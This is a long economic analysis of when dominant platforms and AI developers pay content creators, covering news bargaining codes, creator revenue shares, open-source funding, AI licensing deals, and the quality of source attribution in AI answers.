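Australia designed its 2021 bargaining code to address the imbalance between platforms and publishers. If a government-designated platform and a publisher could not agree on a price, each would submit one offer and an arbitrator would have to choose between them. An extreme offer would probably lose, so both sides had a reason to be moderate.

Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. Microsoft weakened the threat by saying that Bing would stay and accept the code. Microsoft risked little, since it had only a few per cent of Australian search, but this small rival improved the sellers' position without buying anything. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, and restored it when the government agreed to consider existing deals before designating a platform.

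Google and Facebook then signed more than 30 agreements with publishers. Rod Sims, who led the competition regulator that designed the code, put their value at more than A$200 million a year. The government never designated either company under the code, so the threat of designation was enough to produce the payments. But Facebook declined to deal with some outlets, including the public broadcaster SBS, and the code did not require publishers to spend the money on journalism.

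In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its agreements, saying that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. The government could have designated Meta, but Meta could have responded by removing news again, as it had recently done in Canada. In December 2024 the government proposed a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by paying publishers. Platforms would owe the charge even if they carried no news, so they could not avoid it by removing news.

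Canada's Online News Act of June 2023 also required large platforms to bargain with publishers. It applied only to platforms that made news available, and in August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Measurement firms found no drop in Canadians' use of Facebook in the following weeks. A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on the two platforms.

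Google, which had also threatened to remove news, agreed in November 2023 to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation. The government had earlier estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million. A single organisation distributes the money, mostly according to how many journalists each outlet employs. Paying per journalist gives publishers a reason to keep their reporters, which a lump sum for their archives does not.

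The simplest explanation for the difference is that Google needed news and Meta did not. People use a search engine to look things up and would notice if it showed no news. Google disputes that news is worth much money to it. In an experiment in eight European countries around the start of 2025, it hid EU publishers' content from 1% of users for about two and a half months. Google reported that these users searched 0.8% less and that its search advertising revenue did not change. It was negotiating over payments at the time, so it had an interest in a low number. The users could also still find news from outside the EU, and a short test on a small share of users cannot measure how dropping news altogether would affect Google's reputation.

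### YouTube's revenue share

YouTube began sharing advertising income with selected video makers in 2007, a few months after Google bought it. No law required this, but smaller sites such as Revver had already started sharing theirs with uploaders, and YouTube needed a steady supply of videos that advertisers were happy to appear beside. Creators have received 55% of the advertising revenue from ordinary videos for more than a decade. YouTube says it paid creators, artists and media companies $70 billion in the three years to January 2024, including payments to music companies and payments from subscription income.

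YouTube shows that a dominant firm can pay for content without being forced to, since it has been the largest site for long videos throughout. It pays without needing exclusive rights, so creators can post the same videos elsewhere. The arrangement lasts because YouTube's income depends on people watching particular videos on its own site. If a popular creator stops making videos, YouTube loses advertising revenue within days. It also knows how much revenue each video earned, whereas an AI developer can rarely tell how much a page in its training data earned.

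The terms are less generous to small creators. In 2018 YouTube stopped paying channels with fewer than 1,000 subscribers or fewer than 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous year. It said that 99% of the affected channels had earned less than $100 a year. From late 2020 it also gave itself the right to run advertisements on videos by people outside the payment scheme without sharing the revenue with them. Both changes fit the prediction that a powerful buyer pays mainly the suppliers it would miss.

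Competition changed what YouTube paid for short videos. TikTok introduced a fund for creators in 2020, and YouTube followed with its own in 2021. Both funds were fixed in size, so a creator's income per view could fall as more people took part. In 2023 YouTube replaced its fund with a share of advertising revenue, so payments rise as that revenue grows. Creators receive 45% of the money allocated to their short videos. Their share for ordinary videos, where YouTube had no comparable rival, stayed at 55%.

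### Twitch and Kick

On the live-streaming site Twitch, which Amazon owns, viewers pay monthly subscriptions to individual streamers. Twitch normally kept half, but it had quietly given some of its most popular streamers 70%. In September 2022 it announced that from June 2023 these streamers would receive 70% only on their first $100,000 a year and half of anything above that. Twitch said live video was expensive to stream. It had by far the largest audience for live streams, and few of its streamers could have taken their viewers elsewhere.

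Kick opened a few months later and offered streamers 95% of subscription income. Under Twitch's new rules, a leading streamer would keep 50% of any additional subscription income. In June 2023 Kick signed one of Twitch's biggest stars, Félix Lengyel, who streams as xQc, for a reported $70 million over two years.

In the same week, Twitch announced that any partnered streamer with enough paying subscribers would get 70% of the first $100,000. In January 2024 it removed the $100,000 limit, lowered the threshold for 70% and added a 60% share for smaller streamers. Twitch's share for streamers stayed well below Kick's 95%, and it also reduced what many streamers earned from subscriptions included with Amazon Prime. Streamers had been complaining since 2022, so Kick was probably not the only cause. Still, a dominant firm reversed most of a cut to its payments within 16 months of announcing it,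 with no change in the law.

Kick may not be a typical competitor. Its backers also founded Stake, an online casino, and Twitch had banned streams of Stake and several similar sites shortly before Kick opened. The backers could afford to lose money on streaming because it brought them gamblers, so the streamers' gains depended partly on an outside business willing to subsidise a newcomer. Investors who cover an AI developer's early losses might play a similar role, but the owners of text already on the web can't take it to a rival, as streamers can with their future work.

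### Google's payments to Mozilla

Mozilla, a non-profit organisation, makes the open-source browser Firefox through a subsidiary. It also runs Common Voice, a public collection of speech recordings that volunteers donate for training speech software. Most of its money comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Mozilla's finance chief testified in 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue and that Google paid about 85% of that, or roughly three-quarters of the total.

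Google pays Mozilla to be the default search engine in Firefox, not to support open software. Only one search engine can be the default, and a rival could buy the position if Google did not. Yahoo did so in 2014, agreeing to pay $375 million a year when Google had been paying about $300 million. Mozilla ended that agreement in 2017 and returned to Google.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying for default placement. Its payments to browser makers, phone makers and others totalled $26.3 billion in 2021. The government asked the court to ban them. Mozilla argued that a ban could destroy Firefox, an independent competitor to Google's own browser, Chrome. In September 2025 the judge barred exclusive agreements but let Google keep paying for default placement, because stopping the payments would seriously harm companies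 that depended on them. He later limited default-placement agreements to one year.

Mozilla's position illustrates Gilbert and Newbery's argument that a monopolist can outbid its rivals because it has more to lose. Mozilla's finance chief expected Microsoft to pay much less if Google could no longer bid, since Bing earned less from each search. A more competitive search market might eventually produce several strong bidders, but removing Google would first have cut funding for open software sharply. This is the strongest evidence in the record that dominance can support upkeep, but the money depends entirely on Google's interest in being the default search engine. Google has no similar reason to pay for Common Voice, which any developer may use.

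### OpenSSL and the Heartbleed flaw

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. In 2014 most of the world's web servers relied on it, including those of many of the richest technology companies. Yet the foundation behind it received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time programmer. The rest of its income came from consulting for clients, who paid for the features they wanted, not for a general check of the code.

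In April 2014 security researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL that they named Heartbleed. A computer can send a server a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection is still open. OpenSSL did not verify that the message was as long as the sender said it was. An attacker could send one byte, say it was 64,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. A contributor had made the mistake more than two years earlier, and the one person who reviewed the change missed it. About 17% of secure web servers, roughly half a million, were vulnerable.

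Within three weeks, 13 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, had each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a joint fund that paid for two full-time OpenSSL programmers and an audit. Everyone could use the improved software, including companies that contributed nothing. The fund resembles the joint research agreements that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin modelled, but the companies contributed equal amounts even though the largest stood to gain far more than the others.

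Under the theory of upkeep, one of these companies should have paid earlier, because a few programmers' salaries were trivial to any of them. None did, which suggests that free-riding was only part of the problem. Each seems to have assumed that such widely used software was already being well maintained. Having fewer, larger users would not necessarily have corrected that assumption.

Large firms did contribute in other ways. A Google researcher was among those who independently found Heartbleed, and two months after its disclosure Google published BoringSSL, its own version of OpenSSL. Google shares BoringSSL's code but maintains it for its own needs and advises others against relying on it. An AI developer that collects its own data is in a similar position.

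The alarm over Heartbleed did not lead to steady funding for similar projects. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed by chance that somebody had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. The attacker had spent more than two years winning the trust of the tool's single, overworked maintainer. Failures like these have a date and a visible cause, but an encyclopaedia that loses editors goes out of date gradually, and its users may never get the kind of shock that brought the 13 companies together.

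### When platforms paid

The record broadly supports the view that dominant platforms pay when a law compels them, when they get something exclusive, or when payment protects their position, but all three conditions need qualification, and what the platform would lose without the content explains more of the outcomes. Laws did not make Google pay in Spain or Meta pay in Canada, because both could leave. German publishers could legally withhold their extracts and still received nothing, while YouTube pays for videos that are available elsewhere.

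| Case | Did the law require payment? | Cost to the platform of going without | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and German extracts, 2014 | Only if publishers insisted | Low | Free licence |
| Google News in Spain, 2014 | Yes | Low | Service closed |
| Meta in Canada, 2023 | Yes | Low | News removed |
| Google in Canada, 2023 | Yes | Uncertain, probably higher | C$100 million a year |
| YouTube's ordinary videos | No | Very high | 55% of advertising revenue |
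| Twitch's leading streamers, 2023 | No | High once Kick had opened | 70% of subscriptions |
| Firefox's default search setting | No | High, since a rival could buy it | Most of Mozilla's income |
| OpenSSL before Heartbleed | No | High, but nobody could withdraw it | Almost nothing |

The idea that payment protects a platform's position is also hard to test, because almost any payment can be described that way. In 2013 Google set up a €60 million fund for French publishers' digital projects, and in 2015 it offered €150 million to publishers across Europe. No law required this and Google gained no exclusive content, but the French government had been considering a fee for links. One check is whether payments stop when the pressure does. Meta stopped paying in Australia once it had shown in Canada that it could do without news. It also stopped paying in France, although the law remained in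 force, and the authority had to order it back into negotiations.

Some payments fit none of the conditions. Since 2005 Google has paid thousands of students and other newcomers to work on open-source projects through its Summer of Code, and the results are free to everyone. The programme probably helps Google find recruits. The Core Infrastructure Initiative received about $1.3 million a year from 13 companies. Firms do support shared resources voluntarily, but in both cases they gave very little relative to their income.

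Competition raised payments in several of these cases. Yahoo's bid increased Mozilla's income by about a quarter, Kick pushed Twitch to restore its streamers' share of revenue, and TikTok's arrival preceded YouTube's first payments for short videos. In each case, the seller had something to offer a rival, either a default search setting or future videos and streams. Competition did not help German newspapers, because the small portals wanted their extracts even less than Google did. Nor did it help OpenSSL, which a dozen large technology companies had good reason to care about but left to one programmer.

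An AI developer that needs a source's future articles resembles YouTube, while one that needs only articles already published resembles Meta. Once a model has been trained on a newspaper's archive, the newspaper can withhold only its future reporting. People who wrote old forum answers have very little to bargain with.

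## What AI developers have paid and credited since 2023

AI developers began paying for text in July 2023, when OpenAI signed a two-year licence with the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. By June 2026, Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) had counted 91 public deals. OpenAI had signed 24 of them, nearly twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. News publishers were the sellers in 48, music and audio companies in 16, and image and video libraries in 12. Many other deals are private. A former Meta dealmaker guesses there are 50 to 100 private deals for each public one, but nobody can check this.

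### What a licence costs

Few licensing prices are public. The table uses figures from Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list that a public-relations firm compiles from press reports. Only about one deal in five on the list has a price, and most of those prices lack confirmation from both sides.

| Seller | Buyer | Signed | Reported price per year ($ million) | Seller's other AI buyers on the list |
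|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | February 2024 | About 60 | OpenAI |
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | 50 or more | Meta, Apple |
| News Corp | Meta | March 2026 | Up to 50 | OpenAI, Apple |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | May 2025 | 20 to 25 | None |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | December 2023 | About 13 | ProRata |
| *Financial Times* | OpenAI | April 2024 | 5 to 10 | Google, ProRata |
| *Times of India* publisher | OpenAI | September 2026 | About 5 | Google |
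| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | September 2026 | About 3 | None |

If we take the middle of each range, these eight deals come to about $211 million a year. Three-quarters of that goes to Reddit and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*. The total is about 0.1% of the $177 billion that businesses are spending on AI this year, by Menlo Ventures' estimate. Undisclosed deals would raise the total. For example, *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) puts Reddit's licence to OpenAI at another $60 million.

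Most of these licences seem to be non-exclusive, since many sellers have several buyers. AP has sold to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, among others. In theory, an extra buyer of a non-exclusive licence raises the seller's income only if that buyer serves customers the others would not have reached. News Corp's case fits this. Meta agreed to pay about as much per year as OpenAI had two years earlier, which roughly doubled News Corp's licence income. But few publishers have as much to sell as News Corp or can as easily afford to sue.

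A developer's size does not predict what it pays. Anthropic takes 55% of business spending on APIs, yet it had no public licence with a news publisher until November 2026, when it reportedly bought AP's live results for the American midterm elections. Neither side has confirmed the deal or its price. OpenAI already had AP's vote counts through the 2028 elections, according to MediaPost. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) says Anthropic had bet that fair use covered its needs while rivals paid. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), reports that some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawler to force it to negotiate, which left Claude short of current news.

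### Open sites and hired experts

Wikipedia's text is free to copy, but the Wikimedia Foundation charges heavy users for a fast, structured feed of articles and edits through Wikimedia Enterprise, which started in 2021. Google became the first paying customer in 2022. In January 2026 the Foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity as customers. The announcement did not mention OpenAI or Anthropic.

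Wikimedia Enterprise is one of the selective incentives that Olson thought could overcome free-riding, and it brings in money from several competing developers. But it earned only about $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, less than 2% of the Wikimedia Foundation's income. Google pays Reddit nearly eighteen times as much. Volunteers write both sites, and Wikipedia is probably at least as useful to a model, but only Reddit can shut developers out.

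Common Crawl, whose web archive most developers have used, has received even less. Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000 in 2023. For the 15 years before that, one family's foundation had supplied nearly all its money. These gifts also do little for the people who wrote the archived pages, many of whom want Common Crawl to stop collecting their work.

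Developers spend far more on data that they commission than on licences. Press reports put 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion for Surge AI and about $870 million for Scale AI, which both recruit people to write answers and grade models' work. Their combined revenue was almost nine times the yearly value of the eight licences above. The companies kept part of this revenue, and Scale also has customers outside the AI industry, but a large gap would remain after adjusting for both. Mercor, a newer competitor that hires doctors, lawyers and bankers, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day.

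Developers pay experts well to write training data that the public never sees. The theory of upkeep predicts this for a market with several rivals, because each can keep the data it commissions to itself. Developers clearly value that secrecy. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Google and OpenAI, which had been customers, cut back their work with it.

### From lump sums to meters

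Most early licences were for flat fees. Digiday reported that Neil Vogel, who runs the magazine publisher People Inc., called its deal with OpenAI "all you can eat" and its later one with Microsoft "a la carte". Microsoft's marketplace, which AP and USA Today Co. have joined, pays publishers by use. Amazon also pays by use for articles from Reach, which owns the British newspaper the *Mirror*. ProRata, a start-up with its own answer engine, shares half its revenue with more than 500 publications. Bria, an AI company, splits revenue equally with members of an American publishers' association who opt in.

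Other companies control crawlers' access to websites. More than 7,000 publisher sites use software from TollBit, which sends bots to a gate where they pay the site's price or leave. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites in 2025 and let owners charge for each crawl. In July 2026 it switched from charging for each page fetched to paying for each page that contributes to an answer, according to *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026).

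Pachal cites research by AirOps, a marketing-software company, in which only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved made it into its final answers. At that rate, and at the same price per page, a publisher would earn about a seventh as much if paid for use instead of crawling. The other 85% still have value, because pages that a model reads but does not cite can shape its answer, and a developer needs a large library to find the right page.

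Exa, a data broker that crawls the web and resells the text, charges $1 per 1,000 pages, or $1,000 for a million. The *Financial Times* recently found one trial account trying to fetch about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses. People Inc. sees tens of thousands of bots a day and allows 38 of them. A publisher that cannot block unapproved bots has little chance of selling its text for much more than a broker charges.

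By October 2026 some publishers thought the market for large deals was closing. One executive at a London industry meeting said talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. Katya Gorchinskaya, a consultant who tracks newsrooms' use of AI, considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. In June, Media and the Machine had argued the opposite, projecting 36 deals for the year, compared with 28 in 2024. Its founder's work centres on such deals, however, and he has some interest in an active market.

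Later events support parts of both views. In November, OpenAI signed deals with two French groups, LVMH's newspapers and magazines and the publisher of *Le Figaro*. On 3 December it renewed its licence with Future, a British magazine company (*OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026)). Developers are still signing licences, but none since News Corp's licence to Meta in March has a reported price above $5 million a year. Axel Springer's three-year licence from December 2023 should be ending about now, and the price of any renewal would be better evidence than the number of new deals.

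### Law or competition

Developers may be paying because rivals would otherwise have better answers, or because courts might otherwise make them pay. The reason matters for market structure because a monopolist could still be sued but would have no rivals to keep up with.

The law has been uncertain throughout. The two California rulings on Anthropic and Meta came within days of each other in June 2025, and the judge in Meta's case warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because AI output could swamp the market for the original books. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, the service it meant to compete with. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the court distinguished that tool from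 generative AI. Whether developers may train generative AI on copyrighted work without permission therefore remains unsettled. *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft may help to settle it, but has not reached trial.

Anthropic, which had never publicly licensed any news, made by far the largest payment, $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The settlement received final court approval in July 2026 and covers only past copying. It equals about seven years of payments under the eight licences in the table, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. American law sets damages for wilful copying at between $750 and $150,000 per work, so a trial could have cost anywhere from about $360 million to $72 billion. The amount therefore reflects the risk of a trial more than how much the books improved Claude.

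In 2024, HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 a book, half of the $5,000 fee from an AI company for a three-year licence. This voluntary price was of the same order as the settlement payment per book, but the buyer was also facing lawsuits.

We can learn more about the role of competition from when the deals were made. Media and the Machine recorded 12 deals in 2023, 28 in 2024 and fewer in 2025. Deals for live access with attribution rose from 2 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and it projects 34 for 2026. If the yearly totals include these deals, deals for training alone rose from 10 in 2023 to 17 in 2024, fell below 10 in 2025, and would number about 2 in 2026.

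Developers thus seem to have mostly stopped buying archives to train on. The two rulings of June 2025 may be one reason, since they reduced the risk of training without a licence. Another is that developers already had the archives. Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026) explains that many negotiations now concern continuing access because developers have already trained on so much of publishers' work. Purchases of live access grew despite the rulings, which suggests that competition drives them. Users notice when a chatbot doesn't know recent news, and publishers can block crawlers from new articles.

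Publishers also combine lawsuits with sales to competing developers. *The New York Times* sells content to Amazon while it sues OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and the browser company Brave. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in August 2025 and settled in May 2026 by signing a licence, shortly after agreeing a separate deal with Google. Robert Thomson, the chief executive of News Corp, said in November that the company would try to get AI companies to pay and would otherwise sue them.

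### Google's single crawler

Publishers depend on Google for readers, and Googlebot fetches their pages for both search results and AI Overviews, so a site that blocks it disappears from search. Sites can block OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which collect pages for AI training, without losing their place in Google's results.

Since 2023 Google has offered site owners a robots.txt setting called Google-Extended. Google says it controls whether the company uses a site's content to train future Gemini models and to inform answers in the Gemini app and in Vertex, its service for businesses. The setting does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, which Google counts as part of search.

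*Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field* (Jing 2026) uses evidence from the government's antitrust case to show how much this distinction mattered. Google kept using content in AI Overviews from publishers who had opted out through Google-Extended, and it considered and rejected finer controls, such as allowing training but not use in answers. According to an internal document, honouring every opt-out would have removed about 80 billion of 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so this was probably only one of Google's training datasets. Still, Jing argues that rivals have to buy or fight for text that Google gets through search. In a Reuters Institute survey that Jing cites, far more large news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers than Google's AI-specific one.

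American courts have so far given publishers no help with this. Judge Amit Mehta, who also decided the search monopoly case, dismissed a case by two newspaper publishers in March 2026, and in September he dismissed two more, by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*. According to Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, the cases failed for different reasons:

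- **Reciprocal dealing:** Chegg and Penske argued that Google required their content in return for search traffic. This theory needs an agreement by each side to buy from the other. The judge found that publishers expected traffic but that Google had never agreed to supply it.
- **Tying:** A seller breaks the law in some cases if it makes customers who want one product take another. The judge held that Google does not promise any particular amount of traffic, and that search and AI Overviews are one product. The newspapers had named their own content as the second product, but Google would be the buyer of that content, not the seller.

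Singh replies by treating Google as a buyer of two rights to publishers' pages, the right to list them in search and the right to use them to train AI and write answers. In Singh's theory, publishers have almost nobody else to give the search right to, and Google uses this power to get the AI right as well, without paying for it. The theory fits the facts that defeated the newspapers' case. There is also a market for the AI right alone, since OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have paid for it. But no court has accepted the theory yet, and Judge Mehta also said that antitrust law could not stand in for legislation on the economic effects of new technology, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026).

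European authorities have gone further. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used its power over firms with "strategic market status" to order Google to give publishers more control. Google introduced a switch that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode but leaves its ordinary search listing in place. Google began with British sites and plans to extend the switch worldwide. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says the switch does not affect ranking, but sites that use it get no visits from the AI features.

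The switch works only for whole sites. Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer it for single pages, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. The CMA also ordered separate opt-outs from training and from fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), but The Keyword found nothing about them in Google's announcement. The order does not require Google to pay.

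A single publisher gains little from using the switch, because Google can usually write the same answer from other sites. The switch gives publishers bargaining power only if many of them use it together.

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI breaks competition rules. In their August complaint, French publishers also asked the competition authority to make Google draw up a payment plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Their legal right to payment for online reuse gives them a stronger starting point than American publishers have.

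### What Google pays for

Google runs two payment pilots. The first pays news publishers for material used in Google News and the Gemini app. It began in December 2025 with titles such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian* and covered more than 400 publications by October 2026 (Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026)). The prices are secret. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) relays a report, based on one unnamed source, that Google asks participants for broad rights that could include training. Publishers who stay out will eventually lose the yearly fee they now get for featuring in Google News, because Google plans to end that programme. Google replied that it had been expanding its partnerships as people's news habits changed.

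The other pilot pays websites when their pages contribute "significantly" to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google decides which contributions are significant and shows each publisher one monthly figure without explaining how it was calculated. Publishers can leave at any time. Small and medium-sized publishers have shown more interest than large ones. About 100 publishers take part, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*.

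Google describes this as an early test of how to reward good content, in addition to the visitors and tools it already provides. It also says it has paid more than 3,000 publications, platforms and other content providers in recent years for extended display rights and special ways of delivering content. In a policy paper reported by Press Gazette, Google says deals for "specialised, non-public" content are the most likely to last. Its own record fits that claim. It pays Reddit about $60 million a year for an organised feed that Reddit could cut off, and until recently it paid nothing for using open web pages in AI Overviews.

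Critics call the second pilot a legal fig leaf, and the timing gives them some support. Google announced its first AI deals with news publishers a day after the European Commission opened its investigation, and described the payment test in the same month as the CMA's order. The investigation alone cannot have caused the first deals, because negotiations must have started earlier, but Google had known for some time that regulators were interested.

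Google's dominance has therefore not led it to support its sources generously. It was Wikimedia Enterprise's first paying customer, which might support the theory of appropriability, but the fee is tiny. Toward open websites, Google behaves much more like the single buyer in monopsony models. Competition from ChatGPT gave it hardly any reason to pay these sites, because rivals could not take the sites' pages away from it.

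### Whether answers name their sources correctly

AI search tools often fail to credit news publishers correctly. In March 2025 Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight of these tools an excerpt from each of 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 answers wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, while ChatGPT got 67% wrong and xAI's Grok 3 got 94% wrong. Gemini and Grok 3 gave made-up or broken links in more than half of their answers. A licence between the developer and the publisher did not ensure correct credit.

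The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC carried out a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, later that year. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from the free versions of four assistants. In 31% of the answers, there was a serious problem with the sources, which were missing, misleading or wrong. Serious problems of any kind appeared in 76% of Gemini's answers, 37% of Copilot's, 36% of ChatGPT's and 30% of Perplexity's. Most of Gemini's were sourcing problems, which affected 72% of its answers and less than 25% of each other assistant's.

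Neither audit included Claude. Developers have replaced all the tested models since, so the percentages are probably too high for today's products. The ranking is also weak evidence about market structure. The company with the best access to publishers' pages did worst in the second audit, while Perplexity, the smallest of the four, did best in both. Perplexity also faces about six lawsuits over the use of content.

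Pachal cites a newer study by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. The study covered 1.4 million prompts and found that ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit for background on topics but seldom credited it. OpenAI pays Reddit, but the people who wrote the posts get no money and little credit.

Licensed publishers also used to get more visits from AI products than unlicensed ones. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) reports that this advantage had almost disappeared by the last quarter of 2025, as licensed publishers' click-through rate from AI systems fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. Unlicensed publishers still got fewer clicks but lost proportionately less.

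### Who gets nothing

Brookings finds that local newspapers, minority-language outlets and individual journalists are almost entirely absent from the licensing market. Even among large publishers, prices vary by location. OpenAI's reported price for the publisher of the *Times of India* is a tenth of what it pays News Corp. For a time, OpenAI seemed to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, according to a Reuters Institute interviewee, but its recent French deals depart from that pattern.

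Contributors to shared sites do even worse. Radsch puts Reddit's users at 50 million, so Google's fee comes to about $1.20 a year per user, and Reddit keeps it. Stack Overflow sold a licence to OpenAI in May 2024, after posts on the site had fallen sharply, and the programmers who wrote the answers got no share of the fee. The Anthropic settlement was unusual in paying individual authors, but it covered only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time. Bloggers, forum members and most foreign writers do not register their work in the United States.

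More competition among AI developers would not help these people, who have nothing to withhold or sue over.

### Whether licences shut out small developers

Licensing may also make the AI market more concentrated. Christian Peukert, an economist who also worked on the Unsplash study, argues that it favours the largest developers. Negotiating and auditing licences costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one. Some licences are exclusive, and others have a similar effect through early access or volume discounts. A newcomer without these licences trains on older and narrower text, so it loses customers and can afford even fewer licences. Peukert expects this to leave fewer AI developers and fewer large publishers, with higher prices for AI users and lower fees for content.

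Licences at the prices in the table would cost a developer $211 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, and more than twice the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Pay-per-use marketplaces reduce this obstacle because a small developer pays only for the few pages it needs.

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that data is an ordinary cost of doing business. Newcomers can scrape public pages, buy datasets, generate synthetic data or raise money from investors, and data owners gain by selling to small buyers as well as large ones. The quality of data can also matter more than the quantity. The paper cites the many laboratories that overtook GPT-4 within about a year as evidence that the need for data did not stop them.

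On training, recent history favours the reply. Anthropic became the leading seller of AI to businesses without a publicly known news licence, and open-weight developers, which have few licences, stay about four months behind the best models. But free access to the web made this possible, and publishers are now closing it off. In May 2026 Dow Jones, News Corp's financial-news company, began refusing all bots except an approved list of more than 60. Synthetic data cannot supply today's news, so a lack of licences could hurt a small developer most when its models need to look up current information. Lawsuits are a further barrier, because a start-up that had copied the same books as Anthropic could not have afforded Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

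Peukert proposes a compulsory licence that would let any qualified developer train on copyrighted web content for a fee. A public body would set and review the fee, much as the US Copyright Royalty Board sets some music royalties. Larger developers would pay more, and collecting societies would distribute the money to large and small owners. Peukert discloses that he belongs to two German collecting societies, and such organisations would have a central role in the system. Brookings reports that a study for the European Parliament also recommends a compulsory licence, but Brookings prefers a version that lets owners opt out and make their own deals.

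Under the proposal, all developers would pay, so none could free-ride. A dominant buyer could not push the price down because it would not set it. The number of developers would then matter much less to creators. For example, a fee of 0.5% on the $177 billion that businesses spend on AI would raise about $885 million a year, four times the total of the eight known licences.

One of its weaknesses is that contributors would have no right to refuse, even if they resented having no say, as some Unsplash photographers may have done. The regulator would also have to judge what a page is worth to a model, which developers themselves struggle to do. If US courts decide that training is fair use, a fee for it would need new legislation, because developers don't need a licence for something the law already permits. Payment would also be based on copyright, so Wikipedia's editors, who have given everyone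 permission to copy their work, would have no obvious claim to the money unless the law set aside a share for open sites.

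## Effects on data quality and model alignment

If upkeep of the commons fails, readers and contributors are harmed first. AI models may also become less accurate or less well behaved, but that depends on several further steps, some of which researchers have tested much more thoroughly than others.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI products draw readers away, and some contributors stop publishing | A randomised experiment on readers and statistical studies of contributors |
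| Market structure changes how much developers do about it | Economic models and comparisons with other industries |
| Models get worse with less human text and more model-made text | Many experiments, often with small models or extreme conditions |
| The text still open to crawlers is less reliable | Measurements of blocking, but not of training sets |
| What training text says about AI changes how models behave | Controlled experiments that disagree about how long the effect lasts |
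| Market structure changes how well models behave | No direct test |

### Training on the output of earlier models

In the best-known experiment on model collapse, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their findings that rare events from the original data vanished and the model's behaviour narrowed.

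Rare material disappears first because a model's output can omit it by chance. Suppose one article in a thousand is about a village dialect, and a model writes a thousand new articles, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of covering it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does. In that case, a model trained only on those articles could not learn about the dialect, and neither could later models trained only on its output.

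Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers do not throw away their human data. If each generation trains on the original human text as well as the output of all earlier models, errors stay within a limit. To illustrate the difference, suppose a model's only task is to estimate people's average height from a batch of measurements. It then generates a batch of made-up heights around that average, and later models learn from them. The table gives the expected squared error of the estimate, with the first model's error set to 1.

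| What each generation trains on | 2nd generation | 10th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 90% previous model's output, 10% new human data | 1.81 | 4.62 | 5.26 |
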